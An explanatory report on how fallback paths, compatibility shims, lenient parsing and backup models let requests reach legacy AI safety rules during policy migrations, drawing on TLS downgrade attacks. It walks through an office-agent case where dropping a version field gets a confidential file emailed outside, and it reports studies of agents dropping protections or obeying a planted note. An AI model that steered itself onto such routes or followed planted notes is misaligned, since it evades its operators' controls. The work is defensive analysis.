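# How fallback paths let attackers reach old rules when AI safety policies are migrated

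## What a safety policy migration is and how old rules stay reachable

A safety policy is the set of rules for what an AI system may do. The operator (the organisation that runs the system) may write these rules in a file, a filter may enforce them, or a developer may train them into a model. A policy migration replaces one version of the policy, or of the format that holds it, with another. The old version, called the legacy rules, usually keeps working alongside the new one for a while.

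During that overlap, a request can take more than one route to a decision, where a route is a sequence of components such as a gateway, a parser and a model. If one route still applies the legacy rules, anyone who can steer a request onto that route gets a decision under those rules. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack, which makes a system use a weaker mode than the best one it supports. The term is familiar from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In *What's in a Downgrade?*, Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018) analysed fifteen such attacks and noted that developers tend to keep supporting weak versions mainly for backward compatibility.

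Little published work deals specifically with downgrade attacks on AI policy migrations. Product documentation and protocol specifications establish that old routes exist in running software. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling tools) dropping protections after an outage or a misleading note, but neither involved replacing an AI safety policy. Applying those findings to a migrated permission rule is an inference, and TLS is the main precedent for it.

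### Where the rules live

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes its permissions from settings files. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes rules that a team can keep under version control and distribute to every developer. Migrating such a policy means rewriting the files, installing them on every machine and making sure that no older copy still applies. The last step is easy to miss. Earlier versions of Claude Code kept a user's personal project settings in the folder where a session started; newer versions generally keep them at the root of the code repository. According to Anthropic, the program still reads the file in the old location, and permission rules from both files apply. An approval that a user gave before the move can therefore remain in effect afterward.

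Filters sit between the agent and the outside world. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a procedure in which engineers clone the active policy, refine the clone, evaluate it offline and review it before rollout. They also compare the clone's predictions with the active policy's, and keep the active policy if the clone fails. Such rules can change quickly. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) reports a system that stores its rules outside the agents and applies new ones without changing the agent, model or prompt. The system passed 27 of 30 rule-change tests, and the three failures came from borderline cases in matching requests to rules.

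Protocols between agents and tools carry safety rules too, such as which requests a server must refuse. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, changed its version negotiation (how two programs agree on which version to use). Earlier revisions did this in an opening handshake, but now every request includes its own version, and the server accepts or rejects each request separately. Migrating a protocol means changing programs at both ends, which often belong to different organisations. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls software that supports both old and new revisions "dual-era". A dual-era server selects its behaviour based on how the client begins the exchange, so the client determines which revision's rules apply.

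Trained behaviour is the slowest of these to migrate. Developers write down how a model should behave and then train towards that document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind updates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a revised Model Spec on August 18, 2026, but the new text did not by itself retrain any model. To complete such a migration, a developer has to train a new version and move traffic to it. One company can also run several sets of trained rules at once. Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution in training, but wrote it for its general-access Claude models and has specialised models that do not fully fit it.

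### Why operators keep the old rules working

Clients upgrade at different speeds. An old MCP client fails when it connects to a server that supports only the new revision, and it has no way to switch to that revision. *MCP Specification Compliance*, from the database company pgEdge, records a related problem. The company's server answered every handshake with a 2024 revision, whatever the client had requested, and OpenAI's Codex refused to connect.

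Maintainers plan around such breakages. Microsoft's *ADR 0027* (2026) proposes that the company's agent-governance tools keep supporting the old protocol for a limited transition period, and Oracle (2026) describes a similar compatibility-first approach for Java servers. The protocol's rules require features marked for removal to stay in the specification for at least twelve months, or ninety days in expedited cases.

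Some operators have an old route by default. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that the official TypeScript client library opens with the 2025 handshake unless a developer opts in to the new revision. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*, the guide to the Ruby library, describes server transports that support both old and new protocol revisions without any configuration.

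Operators also fear outages, because refused requests mean lost work and lost money. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured the lost work by giving agents jobs with a compulsory safeguard, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and then making the safeguard fail. With a gate that only blocked unprotected actions, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 jobs. When the gate also pointed the agent to a compliant alternative, the model finished 21 of 33. Refusal was safe in both set-ups, but an operator who has only the blocking gate will feel pressure to loosen it.

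A new policy may also block legitimate work as soon as it is released, and the operator can go back quickly only if the old version is still intact and loadable. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) addresses a related risk by including recovery among its compatibility checks for upgraded agent components, since a component that performs better may still leave the system unable to recover from its failures.

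### Fallbacks, shims and lenient parsing

A fallback path is a route that a system uses when the preferred one fails or isn't recognised. In its automatic mode, the TypeScript client for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) first tries the new revision, then falls back to the old handshake if the server supports only the 2025 protocol. According to MCP's *Protocol versions*, this fallback adds one round trip and produces no error.

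A compatibility shim is code that accepts old inputs and either translates them or handles them under the old rules. Under Microsoft's proposal, for example, servers would still accept a handshake message that the new revision makes obsolete, but ignore it. That shim is harmless, but one that also selects the permission rules could let an attacker reach the old ones.

Lenient parsing means accepting malformed, incomplete or unknown input by ignoring or guessing at parts of it. If a Claude Code user's settings file contains one malformed permission rule, the program skips that rule and applies the rest. It shows a warning in an interactive session but no dialog in a non-interactive run. If the skipped rule was a prohibition, it no longer applies. Anthropic is more careful with settings that an organisation enforces, and some of those fall back to a stricter value until somebody repairs the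 entry.

Internet engineers long followed the robustness principle, which advises programs to be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that tolerating unexpected input is no longer best practice in all cases, because tolerated errors become entrenched and later programs have to reproduce them. They accept that some temporary tolerance is unavoidable. Their argument is mostly about interoperability. Tolerance is more directly dangerous in a policy engine, because the missing or garbled input may be what selects the rules.

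A system fails open if it allows an action when a check cannot finish, and fails closed if it refuses the action. Many mail servers fail open. Alashwali and Rasmussen describe servers that can encrypt a connection but send plain text if encryption fails for any reason. An MCP server that has dropped support for the oldest clients must fail closed by refusing requests that have no version header.

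### The office agent

For example, an office agent might read a company's documents and send email for its staff. Version 1 of its policy allows email to any address, while version 2 allows only company addresses. Some internal tools still produce requests in the old format, which had no version field, so the engineers add a shim that treats any request without the field as version 1.

| Version field | Recipient | Rules applied | Result |
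|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Company address | Version 2 | Allowed |
| 2 | Outside address | Version 2 | Refused |
| Absent | Company address | Version 1 | Allowed |
| Absent | Outside address | Version 1 | Allowed |

Suppose an attacker wants the agent to send a confidential file to an outside address. When the request's version field is set to 2, the policy engine loads version 2, compares the recipient's address with the company's domain and refuses. The attacker then resubmits the request with the same credentials, recipient and attachment but no version field, so the shim labels it version 1. The engine loads version 1, which doesn't restrict recipients, and the agent sends the file. The attacker doesn't need a gap in version 2's wording, because the engine never applies version 2 to the second request.

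The effective policy is what an attacker can get past the system by any available route. Here it is version 1 in full, although the operator's records list version 2 as active. The shim guesses correctly for every old tool, but any sender can leave out a field and trigger the same guess.

The example is invented, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has contained a rule much like the shim. MCP's *Transports* (2025) advised servers to assume the March 2025 version when a request had no version header and nothing else identified the version. MCP's later *Streamable HTTP* makes that assumption optional and allows it only for servers that still support clients from before June 2025. All other servers must reject the request.

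In MCP, a missing header determines which protocol version the server uses, not what the client is permitted to do. Omitting it weakens security only if the server applies some safeguard to the new version alone. pgEdge's server has such a safeguard, since it compares a request's headers with its body for modern requests but not for legacy ones. Its developers also closed a gap similar to the one in the office example. Without this fix, the server would have "silently served" a request as legacy if the header announced the new version but the body omitted or misspelled the matching field. The server now follows the header in such cases. By design, it still treats a request as legacy if neither the header nor the body signals the new version. pgEdge records all this as compliance work, not as a response to an attack.

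### What the attacker controls

To reach the old rules in the office agent, an attacker only needs to control a field in the request. A compromised internal tool can do this, and so can anyone able to call the policy engine directly or alter messages on the way to it. The server behaviour that makes this possible is documented, but its use against an AI permission rule is inferred from attacks on TLS, in which attackers altered the opening messages between two computers.

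Other attackers control only a file that the agent reads, not the request itself. Han (2026), in *Nothing Breaks*, tested this with agents that maintain server configurations. The planted file was a compatibility note, written like ordinary engineering advice, that recommended an older encryption setting over a quantum-resistant one. GPT-5.1 removed the stronger setting from a simulated configuration in all 40 runs with the note, compared with none of 40 with a neutral document. It also removed the setting from a real configuration file in all 20 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, however, resisted the note in all 30 of its runs. For the office agent, a similar attack would be a note in a shared folder that recommends the old request format. Han's experiment suggests this attack is plausible but did not test it.

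An attacker may also be able to do nothing more than cause an error or an outage. Ma and colleagues describe an agent whose file scanner shares a request quota with another application, so whoever runs that application can make the scanner unavailable by using up the quota. In their tests of seven models, agents lost a required protection after a fault in 41 of 249 runs when the faults targeted the safeguard, and in 9 of 247 when the faults were random. Part of that gap arises because agents encountered the faults at different rates in the two conditions. Even with no injected fault, 84 of 251 runs lacked a required protection. Still, this kind of attack doesn't require writing instructions or changing tools. If the office agent's version 2 check depended on a staff directory, overloading the directory might be enough to make the agent look for an older mail tool.

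When safety rules are trained into a model, the choice of model affects which rules apply. Claude Code users can select a model with a command-line option. A model that their organisation sets centrally is only a starting default, and administrators enforce the choice through separate lists of allowed and denied models. The program also supports a fallback chain, which is an ordered list of models to try when the first is unavailable or returns an error. An attacker who can cause errors might therefore reach an older model without naming it. Older models remain available for some time. *Deprecation notice* reproduces an OpenAI announcement telling customers that models would be retired over three to six months on set dates, including July 23, 2026. Whether an older model is more permissive depends on the request and has to be tested.

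### Deliberate and accidental downgrades

A downgrade is deliberate when someone causes it to get the weaker treatment, and accidental when it results from an old client, an ordinary failure or a configuration error. For example, an outdated calendar tool that never sends the version field can email a stranger because of a typo, and the office agent will allow it under the same legacy rule the attacker used.

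The experiments also include accidents. Ma and colleagues used random faults to represent everyday failures, and Han's agents removed the stronger encryption in 5 of 180 runs with no attacker present. Han also produced a downgrade without an agent. Two websites shared one server address, and the configuration turned on quantum-resistant encryption for the site the client was visiting. The server accepted the configuration as valid, but the client got the older encryption because the default site's settings took effect before the server had identified the requested site.

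Omitting a field can also make old rules apply in policy files. If an access policy in Amazon's cloud doesn't specify a version, it can't use newer features such as variables. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains that the 2008 policy language, which applies by default, reads variables as literal text, so a prohibition written with a variable would normally match nobody.

Closing the old route stops both deliberate and accidental downgrades, but the rate of accidents is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who can choose the moment and try again. Logs may not show which downgrades were deliberate. For example, the office agent's shim can't distinguish a request from an old tool from one whose sender deleted the field on purpose.

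## How TLS downgrade attacks worked and what stopped them

TLS lets two computers agree on how to encrypt their traffic before they exchange any data. The client, usually a browser, first sends the newest protocol version it supports, a random number and a list of cipher suites, which are named combinations of algorithms. The server replies with its choice of version and suite, its own random number and a certificate containing its public key. The two sides then derive secret keys for the session. This exchange, called the handshake, begins before they share any secret, so an attacker on the network can read, alter or drop its first messages. The protocol's versions were SSL 2.0 and 3.0, then TLS 1.0 to 1.3, and after each upgrade many browsers and servers still accepted the older ones.

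### Retrying with an older version: POODLE

Some web servers had bugs that made handshakes with newer versions of TLS fail. Browser makers worked around the bugs with a retry procedure known as the downgrade dance. The browser first offered its newest version. If the handshake failed for any reason, the browser tried again with an older one, and it could continue down to SSL 3.0, which was nearly 18 years old in 2014.

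*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) described how an attacker could force a browser to fall back to SSL 3.0. The attacker drops every handshake message that offers TLS. The browser can't distinguish this interference from an incompatible server, so it retries with SSL 3.0, and the server accepts as it would from an old browser. To detect tampering, both sides check at the end of a handshake that they saw the same messages. But the check covers only that attempt, and in the last attempt the browser did offer SSL 3.0, so the check passes.

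The attacker then exploits a flaw in SSL 3.0. The protocol encrypts data in blocks and fills the last block with padding, which its integrity check doesn't cover. A script on a malicious web page makes the victim's browser send requests to the target site. In each request, the attacker copies an encrypted block containing part of a login cookie over the padding. The server accepts about one altered request in 256, and each acceptance reveals one byte of the cookie. A 16-byte cookie would take about 4,096 requests.

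According to Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014), nearly all browsers supported SSL 3.0 and retried failed connections with older versions. Möller and colleagues experimented with a proof of concept but published no count of exposed servers, so this report relies on their description of browser behaviour instead of a measured rate.

### Altering the offer: Logjam

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of cryptography that vendors could ship abroad, and SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included weakened "export-grade" suites to comply. Some of these suites used Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each side combines its own secret number with a public number from the other. The method's security depends on a large prime, and the export suites capped that prime at 512 bits. The rules later lapsed, and modern browsers never negotiate export suites, but in 2015 many servers still accepted them.

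Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe Logjam, an attack they first published in 2015, which uses such a server against a modern browser:

1. The browser offers strong Diffie-Hellman suites, and the attacker replaces them with an export-grade one.
2. The server picks the export suite, chooses a 512-bit prime, and signs the prime together with its public number and both sides' random numbers.
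3. The attacker edits the server's reply so that it names a strong suite, but forwards the signed values unchanged.
4. The browser finds the signature valid, because it doesn't cover the name of the suite, and continues with the weak prime.
5. The attacker computes the server's secret number, derives the session keys and forges the closing check.

The browser's makers had removed the weak mode, and the browser still ended up with a weak key because the server supported it.

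The attacker has to complete the last step while the browser waits. Most of the computation depends only on the prime, and 92% of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman used one of two primes. The researchers spent a week preparing for each prime and could then break a single connection in a median of 70 seconds. Browsers usually give up sooner, but the researchers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending warnings that reset its timer.

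In scans from March 2015, about 45,100 (8.4%) of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Without an attacker's interference, typical connections to only 118 sites would have used a 512-bit prime, so an operator who looked only at ordinary traffic would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

### A forgotten server: DROWN

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an old protocol can endanger people who never use it. In the general form of the attack, the victim's browser and the web server both use modern TLS throughout. The attacker only needs another server, such as an old mail server, that accepts SSL 2.0 and has the same private key.

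The attack works on connections in which the browser chooses a secret and encrypts it with the server's public RSA key. The attacker records about 1,000 of these connections, modifies the encrypted secrets and submits them to the old server in about 40,000 SSL 2.0 connections. From the server's responses, the attacker can tell whether a modified message decrypted to something well formed and recover part of its contents. By repeating this, the attacker eventually recovers the secret from one of the recorded connections. Aviram and colleagues carried out the attack in under eight hours on rented computers for $440.

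"DROWN: Breaking TLS using SSLv2" reported internet-wide scans in which 17% of HTTPS servers supported SSL 2.0 directly, while 33% were vulnerable to the DROWN attack. Most of the difference came from organisations using the same key on several machines. Mail servers were a large part of the problem. On the main mail port, 28% of servers accepted SSL 2.0, often because their operators enabled every available version on the assumption that obsolete encryption was better than none.

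The researchers also found a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let a client select cipher suites the administrator had disabled. An unusual client could therefore still connect using SSL 2.0 when it appeared to be off. A faster variant of DROWN exploited other OpenSSL bugs and took less than a minute, fast enough to tamper with a live connection. About 26% of HTTPS servers were vulnerable to that variant.

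### Falling back to plaintext: STARTTLS stripping

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the SMTP protocol, which originally had no encryption. Engineers added it in 2002 with a command called STARTTLS. The sending server connects in plaintext, and the receiving server lists the features it supports. If the list includes STARTTLS, the sender issues the command and a TLS handshake begins. If STARTTLS is missing or the handshake fails, most senders deliver the message in plaintext.

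A device on the network can therefore prevent encryption by deleting the feature from the list or garbling the command. In *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (2015), Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues measured how often this happened. They tried to start encryption with mail servers across the public internet and looked for altered feature lists and error messages that repeated a garbled command. They found signs of tampering at 41,405 servers in more than 190 countries. This is probably an undercount, because most servers that refused the command didn't repeat it back.

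In one week of April 2015, tampering affected 96% of the mail sent from Tunisia to Gmail, and more than 20% in six other countries. Much of the tampering probably came from security products that inspect mail. Cisco, for example, advertised firewalls that overwrite the STARTTLS command with a row of Xs. The messages crossed the internet unencrypted even if the administrators meant no harm.

Durumeric and colleagues observed downgrades taking place. This is stronger evidence than the figures for Logjam and DROWN, which came from scans for servers that an attacker could have exploited.

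### Classifying the attacks

Alashwali and Rasmussen's study of fifteen downgrade attacks produced a taxonomy with four parts. It fits STARTTLS stripping as follows.

| Part | What it describes | Categories | STARTTLS stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element | What the attacker changes or removes | Algorithm, version or the whole TLS layer | The whole TLS layer |
| Vulnerability | Where the flaw lies | Implementation, design or trust model | Design |
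| Method | How the attacker interferes | Modifying, dropping or injecting messages | Modifying, though dropping could also work |
| Damage | What the victim loses | Broken or weakened security | Broken security |

The vulnerability entry is the least obvious. Alashwali and Rasmussen blame the design when a mail server sends plaintext after a failed handshake, because the SMTP specification doesn't require TLS. The server is behaving correctly, even though it seems misconfigured. They put the fast variant of DROWN under the trust model because it depends on servers sharing a key. These categories need different repairs. A programmer can patch an implementation, but a design flaw requires a new specification, and a shared key requires operators to change how they deploy their servers.

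"Broken" means that the attacker defeats a main guarantee, such as secrecy, while "weakened" means that the two sides settle for a less preferred mode that nobody has yet broken. Only two of the fifteen attacks count as weakened. But just six had working implementations, and Alashwali and Rasmussen classified the others, including STARTTLS stripping, partly on worst-case assumptions.

### A definition of downgrade resilience

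The taxonomy describes attacks after the fact. In *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols*, Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016) argue that to rule them out, a protocol must guarantee that two computers always end up with the mode they would have chosen if nobody had interfered.

To state this precisely, let $\pi$ be one computer's run of the protocol and $\pi'$ the matching run on the other computer. Each run starts from a configuration, $\mathit{cfg}$, which lists what that computer supports and prefers, and ends with a negotiated $\mathit{mode}$. The function $\mathit{Nego}$ takes two configurations and returns the mode they should produce without an attacker. The condition $\mathit{DP}$ picks out the pairs of configurations for which the protocol promises protection. The run $\pi$ is downgraded if it completes and

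$$\mathit{DP}(\pi.\mathit{cfg},\ \pi'.\mathit{cfg}) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi.\mathit{mode} \neq \mathit{Nego}(\pi.\mathit{cfg},\ \pi'.\mathit{cfg}).$$

A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of bringing this about.

Bhargavan and colleagues prove that, under this definition, security in the protected configurations depends only on the modes that two computers would choose without an attacker's interference. The computers can therefore keep supporting a weak old mode without harm, as long as they would never choose it in an honest negotiation. But if both accept a completely broken mode, no cryptographic check can stop an attacker from steering them to it.

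SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, meets the definition when clients log in with public keys, because both sides sign every message that determines the mode. TLS 1.0 to 1.2 generally don't meet it, as the Logjam attack showed.

The researchers also define a more basic property, negotiation correctness, which requires that computers never end up in a mode their configuration disables. FREAK, an attack similar to Logjam, violated this property because some clients accepted export-grade RSA keys even though they never offered export-grade RSA.

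In the general form of DROWN, the browser and server negotiate the mode they should, so the attack isn't a downgrade under this definition. Correct negotiation can't protect a connection if a weaker server uses the same key.

### The repairs and their limits

SSL 2.0 didn't authenticate the handshake, so an attacker could delete the strong cipher suites from the client's list without detection. SSL 3.0 added a closing check, in which each side uses the new session secret to compute a code over its own transcript of the handshake messages. But the code depends on the same key exchange the attacker is trying to weaken. In Logjam, the attacker breaks the weak key first and then forges the code.

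TLS 1.3 closes that gap by having the server sign the whole transcript with its long-term key. If an attacker alters the list of suites, the signature no longer matches what the browser sent. Bhargavan and colleagues still found three possible downgrades in draft 10 of TLS 1.3. Two of them moved the connection to TLS 1.2 or earlier, where the server doesn't sign the whole transcript. The third worked because the transcript restarted whenever the server asked the client for different key-exchange parameters. Draft 11 fixed this by continuing the transcript across such requests.

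POODLE needed a separate fix because transcript checks can't link a retry to the failed attempt before it. Möller and colleagues recommended a fallback signal, later standardised in RFC 7507. A browser that retries with an older version adds a special value to its list of cipher suites. If the server supports a newer version than the browser offers, the retry was unnecessary, so the server refuses the connection. An old server doesn't recognise the value and ignores it, so the browser can still connect.

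The signal works only if both the browser and the server have been updated. An attacker can still block the connection entirely, which denies the user access but doesn't expose their data. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that an attacker may also be able to get around the signal in TLS 1.2, because that version has downgrade weaknesses of its own.

Their own proposal, designed with the TLS 1.3 working group, put a downgrade marker in the server's random number. Servers sign that number even in older versions, at least when they use Diffie-Hellman. In draft 11, the server included its highest supported version there, and the browser compared it with the version they had negotiated. In RFC 8446, the final TLS 1.3 standard, a TLS 1.3 server instead includes a fixed marker whenever it agrees to an older version. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it receives the marker,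 because the two should have agreed on TLS 1.3.

The change is small, and software without it still works, but it protects a connection only if both the client and the server implement it. It also gives no comparable protection to connections that use the older RSA key exchange, in which the server doesn't sign its random number.

Removing the old version is simpler and more complete. Disabling SSL 3.0 in either the browser or the server stops POODLE altogether. After Logjam, browser makers stopped accepting the shortest primes without waiting for every server to change. After DROWN, OpenSSL's developers made it impossible to configure a TLS server vulnerable to the attack.

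Removing an old protocol can also cause failures. The share of Gmail's outgoing mail sent over encrypted connections fell from 73% to 50% in October 2014, reaching its low on the day POODLE was publicly disclosed. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that administrators misconfigured their mail servers while trying to disable SSL 3.0. If so, trying to prevent downgrades to SSL 3.0 caused more mail to be sent in plaintext.

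Standards bodies can prohibit a protocol version, but they can't disable it on servers that already support it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, prohibited SSL 2.0 in 2011, and five years later Aviram and colleagues found that 17% of HTTPS servers still supported it. The same limitation applies to RFC 8996, which retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2021.

None of the handshake fixes prevents STARTTLS stripping, because the tampering happens before TLS begins. To prevent it, the sender has to know in advance that the recipient supports encryption. Websites can tell browsers to use only HTTPS on future visits, and Durumeric and colleagues suggested something similar for mail. This is a form of pinning, or fixing the accepted version in advance so that no fallback is possible. It can protect a sender only after the sender learns the rule.

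Mail software still had trouble with this negotiation. Poddebniak, Ising and colleagues later built a toolkit with more than 100 test cases for it. They found over 40 problems in tests of 28 mail clients and 23 servers, according to FOSDEM's *Security of STARTTLS in the E-Mail Context*.

### How far the comparison with AI policies holds

Some AI systems have fallbacks similar to the TLS downgrade dance. An MCP client may probe for the new revision and fall back to an older one if the probe fails, and a fallback chain may move to an older model after an error. The idea that attackers could use these fallbacks to escape an AI safety policy is still an inference. As in RFC 7507, the component that retries could label the request as a retry, and a policy engine that supports the new rules could then refuse to apply the old ones.

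The office agent's version field resembles the unprotected offer in Logjam, since anything that handles the request on the way can change it. The operator could have each tool sign its whole request, including the field. But old tools don't produce signatures, so the engine would have to accept unsigned requests from them, and an attacker could remove the signature from a new tool's request. Mail servers have the same problem with STARTTLS, because when another server doesn't appear to offer it, that server may be old or someone may have altered its message. If the engine had a list of the tools that have migrated, it could reject unsigned requests that claim to come from them.

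DROWN's closest counterpart would be an old gateway that accepts the same credentials as the new one. Testing the new gateway wouldn't reveal the problem. Claude Code still reads a file of old approvals, which is a documented case of a leftover source of permissions, though not of an attack.

The comparison is weaker when the attacker is an authorised user. Alashwali and Rasmussen assume an outsider who interferes with messages between two honest computers, and the protection that Bhargavan and colleagues define requires honest credentials. An employee who wants the office agent to leak a file can write a request in the old format and sign it properly. Formally, this isn't a downgrade, because the employee's client advertises support for only version 1, the engine supports both versions, and $\mathit{Nego}$ correctly returns version 1.

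Authenticating the exchange can't help here because nobody has tampered with it. The engine must either check its own records to see whether a sender may still use version 1 or stop accepting version 1 altogether. The agent itself can also be vulnerable, as in Han's experiments with planted documents.

A downgrade may also be more useful to an attacker in an AI system. In TLS, the attacker usually has to break the weaker mode afterwards, which took a week of preparation in Logjam and hundreds of requests per byte in POODLE. An old permission rule permits the harmful action as soon as the engine applies it, with no further work by the attacker.

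SSL 2.0 lasted so long partly because website owners and browser makers had to coordinate changes across millions of machines that none of them controlled. A company that runs its own AI agent, internal tools and policy engine has an advantage because it can update all of them and then pin the engine to version 2. That advantage shrinks when the agent connects to other companies' servers or relies on a model that someone else hosts.

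TLS's ordering of versions is the hardest part to copy for AI safety policies. The fallback signal works because a server can compare two version numbers and treat the higher one as safer. Safety policies have no agreed order, since a rewritten policy or retrained model may be stricter about one kind of request and more permissive about another.

Suppose version 2 of the office agent's policy also lets the agent share calendars with outsiders, which version 1 prohibited. An attacker who can choose the version for each request can have the agent send email outside the company under version 1 and share calendars with outsiders under version 2. The effective policy is more permissive than either version alone. Rejecting earlier versions would enforce the operator's latest decision, but it wouldn't restore version 1's protection for calendars. An engineer can find such differences by comparing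 the two versions action by action if the rules are in a file. If the rules are trained into a model, the engineer has to send both models the same requests and compare the results, which may not hold for requests outside the test.

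## Listing every route to the old rules and measuring the exposure

The first practical step of a migration is to list every route to the old rules, because an operator can't compare the old and new rules without knowing everywhere the old ones still apply. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, recommends the same order for replacing encryption algorithms. An organisation first finds out where it uses them, then draws up a prioritised list of repairs. The paper also warns that the people who built a legacy system have often left by the time it needs changing. Applying this advice to AI safety policies is an inference.

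### What the inventory records

Each entry should record what selects the route, who can influence that selection, which rules apply at the end, and whether use of the route is logged. The table gives this information for the office agent. In this example, the company runs many policy servers, a load balancer spreads requests among them, and the old endpoint (the web address where programs previously sent requests) still works.

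| Route | What selects it | Who can influence the selection | Rules at the end | Logged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing version field | The shim labels the request version 1 | Anyone who writes or relays the request | Version 1 | Yes, but it looks like any other version 1 request |
| Parse error | The new parser fails and the engine retries with the old one | Anyone who can send a malformed request | Version 1 | The error, but not the retry |
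| Lagging server | The load balancer picks a server that hasn't received version 2 | Nobody directly, but a sender can keep trying | Version 1 | The decision, but not the policy version |
| Cached policy | The gateway can't reach the policy store and uses its saved copy | Anyone who can block or overload the store | Whichever version the gateway last saved | No |
| Old endpoint | The caller uses the old address | Anyone with valid credentials who can reach the address | Version 1 | In a separate log |
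| Backup model | The main model returns an error or times out | Anyone who can cause errors or use up the quota | Version 2's file, but an older model's training | The model's name, but not the reason |

The entries are invented, though some have documented counterparts. pgEdge's documentation is close to a real entry for the first row, because it lists the signals that mark a request as modern and names the source file that checks them. Old endpoints are common enough that the security organisation OWASP put them on its list of major API risks. *API 09:2019 — Improper assets management*, a summary of OWASP's entry, explains that companies leave old versions running for compatibility, often with access to live data, and that an attacker who logs in to one endpoint may be able to switch to another. The lagging-server and cached-policy rows are inferences from how distributed systems generally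 work.

An engineer can start looking for routes where data enters the system. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) identify three direct ways in: someone outside calls one of the system's functions, a function reads stored data such as a file, or a function calls another system and receives a reply. For the office agent, these correspond to requests, saved policies and error messages from the main model. The engineer checks whether each input could change which rules apply. The engineer can also work in the opposite direction, tracing every stored copy of version 1 back to whatever loads it, which may turn up a forgotten server.

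One route to the old rules can have several fields that select which rules apply. Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests state their version in the body and repeat it in a header so that gateways can route them without reading the body. If the header and body disagreed, the gateway and the server could apply different rules to the same request, so the MCP specification requires servers to reject it.

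The content of a request can also be a selector. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested a scheme that sends 10% of requests back to the old model, choosing those whose answers the upgrade seems most likely to have made worse. The scheme was meant to preserve correct answers to maths and coding problems, and it showed a clear net gain for only one of the three upgrades compared. The paper didn't test safety, but under such a scheme anyone who writes a request has some influence over which model answers it.

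The third column should include people who never send a request. Han's planted compatibility note, for example, worked through a document the agent retrieved. Any list of routes will also be incomplete, because agents look for new paths when a tool fails, as Ma and colleagues describe.

Barker and colleagues advise that software provide a way to tell when deployed systems have moved off the old algorithms. A policy engine could do this by recording, with every decision, the policy version and why it was chosen. Recording the reason is especially useful when there are backup models. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five genuine migrations away from a retired model happened after the model had stopped responding, and that the failures were often quiet. An application with a working backup might show even fewer symptoms and run on the older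 model until somebody checked.

### The union rule

The inventory makes it possible to define the effective policy exactly. Let $R$ be the set of routes that a particular attacker can reach, and let $P(r)$ be the set of actions permitted by the rules at the end of route $r$. The effective policy for that attacker is

$$E = \bigcup_{r \in R} P(r).$$

The attacker can get an action past the system if at least one route in $R$ permits it, so adding a route can enlarge $E$ but can't shrink it, however strict the new rules are. Manadhata and Wing prove a related theorem about software: if a new version only adds entry points, every potential attack on the old version remains and at least one more is added. They count any exchange of data with the outside as a potential attack, so the theorem is about opportunities for attack, not successful attacks.

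$R$ differs between attackers. An outsider who can only email the agent may have no control over the version field, while a compromised internal tool can omit it. The operator can shrink $E$ by preventing the attacker from influencing the selection, which removes a route from $R$, or by changing the rules at the end of the route. In the key-exchange proof by Bhargavan and colleagues, a weak mode is harmless when the attacker cannot influence the selection. They also prove a counterpart to changing the rules, which is that a computer is protected against downgrades if every mode it might negotiate properly authenticates the exchange, including the details that determine the mode.

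The union rule matters even when the new policy is looser in places. If version 2 newly allows calendar sharing, for example, an attacker can share calendars under version 2 and still use version 1 for anything version 2 prohibits, so the company is more exposed during the overlap than before the migration.

The company can avoid this by introducing version 2's prohibitions first and holding back its new permissions until the old routes are closed. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the sets of actions that the two versions permit, the interim policy permits only $P_1 \cap P_2$. Running it alongside version 1 gives

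$$P_1 \cup (P_1 \cap P_2) = P_1,$$

which is no looser than the policy the company started with. The cost is that staff have to wait for calendar sharing.

The formula treats each action separately, so it can understate the danger when actions combine. Suppose version 1 lets the agent attach files to calendar entries but not share the calendar, and version 2 does the reverse. An attacker could attach a file under version 1 and then share the calendar under version 2.

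### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the company has a test set of harmful requests, of which the new rules pass 1% and the old rules pass 20%. Three of its hundred policy servers haven't received version 2, so 3% of ordinary traffic takes the old path. If the company sends each test request once through the load balancer, the expected pass rate is

$$0.97 \times 1\% + 0.03 \times 20\% = 1.57\%.$$

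An attacker who can choose the old path gets 20% of requests through, nearly thirteen times the average, which on a dashboard looks only slightly above the intended 1%. An attacker who tries both paths gets between 20% and 21% through, depending on how many of the requests that pass the new rules also pass the old ones.

Random routing gives less protection than the 3% figure suggests, because the attacker can try again. If each try independently has a probability $p$ of reaching a lagging server, the probability that at least one of $K$ tries does so is

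$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

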